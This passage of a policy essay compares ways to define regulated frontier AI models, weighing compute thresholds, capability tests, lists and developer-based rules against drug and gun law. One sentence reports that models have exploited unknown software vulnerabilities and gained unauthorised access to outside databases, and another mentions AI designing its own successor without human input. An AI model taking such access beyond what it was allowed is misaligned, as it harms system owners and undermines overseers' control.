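The ratio changes if makers redesign their products to escape the list. If the makers of 3 listed products do this, the list misses 7 dangerous products instead of 4, and the functional test is better once M exceeds 1.5H. Lists are therefore easiest to defend where products are difficult to redesign.

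The number of harmless products matters even more. If the same 10 dangerous products are among 1,000, a test that wrongly catches a tenth of the harmless ones catches 99, and M would have to exceed 33H. A test that works well on a small group of suspicious products can therefore be a poor choice for a whole market.

The harm from each kind of error also differs between fields. A missed nerve agent could kill many people, while a laboratory that must justify its stock of a harmless chemical loses little, so a very broad definition suits the Chemical Weapons Convention. Missing a mild stimulant does much less harm, and a definition that wrongly covers a harmless substance may send someone to prison. This is one reason the vagueness challenges to the Analogue Act deserved to be taken seriously.

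### How AI differs from drugs and guns

Wrongly covering a harmless AI model is usually much less serious than wrongly convicting someone over a harmless drug. Current American laws on frontier models mostly require reports, and the penalties are fines. Wrongly covering a model therefore does little harm, at least to large companies, so a broad or slightly vague definition is easier to justify than in drug law. This would change if a treaty like the one MIRI proposes banned large training runs altogether.

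Frontier developers are also few and easy to find, unlike the drug suppliers who can close a website and reopen under another name. A company that rents thousands of chips has an address, employees and records, and a regulator can ask it what it plans to train. This advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes a model, because thousands of people can then modify it, as they did with Meta's Llama models.

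AI capability also keeps rising, whereas fentanyl is no stronger now than when chemists first made it. An AI model can become more capable after its release when someone gives it better tools, and developers can build an equally capable model more cheaply each year. A definition based on a fixed level of capability will therefore cover more models over time.

If the fixed level is dangerous, the additional models are dangerous too, though critics may call it overreach to cover them. A better objection is that defences also improve. A model that can find a certain kind of software flaw is less dangerous once people have fixed most flaws of that kind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* makes the related point that careful development at the frontier can give people time to build defences before the same abilities spread. The right level for a capability test may therefore need to change in response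 to defences, not just to the best model of the year.

### Should compute be the first filter?

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, and want to use it only to decide which models to test. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a system in which regulators would require tests of every model above the threshold, then restrict only those that the tests show to be dangerous. Testing every new model would burden start-ups, and most of the tests would find nothing. The article adds that the alternatives, such as counting users, are less closely related to performance, and many can be measured only after release.

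A made-up example shows how much testing a filter can save. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and that tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Testing all 10,000 finds 90 dangerous models. Suppose also that a compute threshold picks out 200 models, including 80 of the dangerous ones. Testing those 200 finds 72. Testing the other 9,800 would find only 18 more, or one for about every 544 tests, and would wrongly flag 978 harmless models.

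If better algorithms made the filter in this example worse, so that only 40 of the dangerous models were among the 200, testing those 200 would find 36 of them. Testing the other 9,800 models would find 54 more, or one for every 181 tests. The disagreement about compute thresholds is largely about how far better algorithms have already weakened the filter.

Cohere's paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab. It argues that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because the measure, such as low birth weight in medicine, is clearly and directly related to the harm. In AI the relationship is much less certain, and some small models outperform far larger ones. For instance, Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon, which had 180 billion.

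Those comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they measure parameters, not training compute. Developers can train a small model on much more text, which narrows the difference in compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives a better reason to doubt that training compute indicates a model's capability. Pretraining once took 90–99% of training compute, and larger runs consistently produced stronger models, but distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training have since weakened that relationship.

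Ball's main argument is that regulators face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold, it will apply only to the largest companies, and smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it. If they leave it unchanged, it will cover much of the industry as computing gets cheaper.

Defenders can reply that the filter is meant to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear, not to stop them from spreading. The Transformer article explicitly sets aside the question of how to handle them later. Catching them early is a reasonable but limited purpose, because better algorithms could soon give the same abilities to models well below the threshold, so the warning would have to be useful within a year or two.

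The reply also assumes that dangerous abilities will first appear above the threshold. In 2024 the Transformer article pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure makes the assumption much less safe for a threshold of 10^26, because some models that advanced the frontier used less compute than that. The largest models may still have used more, so the threshold still has some use. The LessWrong commenter backslashN sees a further problem for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than people thought, unmonitored groups may soon be large enough.

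Ball's later article, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, adds that developers might spread one training run across several data centres. If data centres had to identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, developers could see from the rule itself how to avoid it, for example by having four sites each perform a quarter of a 10^26 run. This is a serious weakness in a rule for data centres, but less so in one that counts all the compute used for a model. To avoid that rule, a developer would have to lie about the total, which the Transformer article describes as very unlikely for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

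In the same article, Ball accepts thresholds for the "contingent and transitory need" of getting the leading companies to talk to the government, but objects to using them for lasting rules that impose costs. Ball warns that such rules could drive AI development out of sight, in a dynamic like the War on Drugs. Cohere's paper also allows for thresholds if regulators update them and combine them with other measures. The two sides are therefore closer than their articles' titles suggest.

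Ball also argued in 2024 that the largest companies already took safety seriously and that advanced AI had caused few obvious harms. These claims have held up less well. Models have since exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Ball was one of the report's advisers and now works at OpenAI.

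The debate has recently shifted to how high the threshold should be. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden small developers and favour rich laboratories, which can more easily absorb the costs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) compares that figure with about 10^27 for leading models. The gap between the threshold and most of Anthropic's 2026 models is less than tenfold. Sacks's concern about cost is reasonable if the duties apply to every developer above 10^25, since a training run of that size costs only about $7 million. It is a much weaker objection to Anthropic's proposal, which is limited to large developers.

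Efficiency may also improve faster than the usual estimates assume. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through work done by AI. A filter based on compute therefore needs a quick way to change the threshold, and preferably a way to cover models it misses.

### Designs that combine both approaches

Legislatures can usually combine a list with a functional definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by adding a functional catch-all to its list. This helps when the definition is hard to apply reliably, because officials can use the list for routine cases and save the harder test for unlisted things. The EU similarly combines a compute threshold with a power to designate equivalent models. California chose not to do this, and its legislators excluded foundation models below the compute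 threshold, according to a State Assembly analysis of SB 53. A catch-all also depends on somebody looking for unlisted things, which is easier when police seize them than when a company has no duty to report its model.

A presumption that a developer can rebut makes the definition match the danger more closely. Under the EU's version, the duties apply while the developer makes its case, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for test results. The company that knows most about the model also has to gather the evidence. A rebuttable presumption would suit class-wide drug bans too, if researchers had a quick way to get a harmless compound exempted. But rebuttal corrects only over-inclusion, so the law still needs a catch-all for dangerous models below the threshold.

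Temporary listing helps officials act in time by letting them control a drug on limited evidence. The control ends unless they justify keeping it. Even temporary listing may be too slow for AI. The DEA's 2026 order on kratom-related opioids took 254 days. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 3.5 in that time.

California's procedure for updating its definitions is slower still. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Only the legislature can adopt those changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly. Letting officials lower the threshold for six months while legislators consider a permanent change might be a fair compromise.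 Officials could respond quickly, but they couldn't permanently extend the law to new companies by themselves.

Advance rulings make a definition more predictable for the people who have to obey it. A gun manufacturer can ask the ATF to classify a product before selling it, which answers much of the complaint about vagueness. But a manufacturer can also submit one design after another until the agency approves one that falls just outside the definition. For AI, a regulator would have to rule on a training plan, because the model would not exist yet, and make the ruling conditional on later tests. This seems workable for a few large developers but not for the thousands of people who modify published models.

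Rules that apply to the developer instead of the model address the problem that people can easily change a listed feature. As Ball's comparison with banks suggests, a company is much less willing to shrink its business to avoid a rule than to cut its computing bill. Developer-based rules can also cover unreleased models, added tools and heavy use of inference compute, none of which a count of training operations captures well. They can also apply before training begins, when there is no model to test.

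SB 53 already combines the two approaches, because its strictest duties depend on both training compute and revenue. The revenue figure includes affiliated companies, so a large group can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. *Trust but Verify* treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California faces. The governor's office has since recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the definition of a frontier model less important but could revive Sacks's objection about small firms.

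The governor's office also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would apply to an activity, so a developer could not avoid it by using less compute. But officials would have to decide how much human involvement takes a project outside the cap, which could be as hard as deciding how much work can remain on a gun kit before it no longer counts as a gun.

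Developer-based rules rely on a company's size, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small firm can distil a capable model, and a new laboratory can spend billions before it earns anything. A rule that applied to any company with high revenue or high AI spending would include the laboratory, but it would miss the small firm unless the law also had a test for the model itself.
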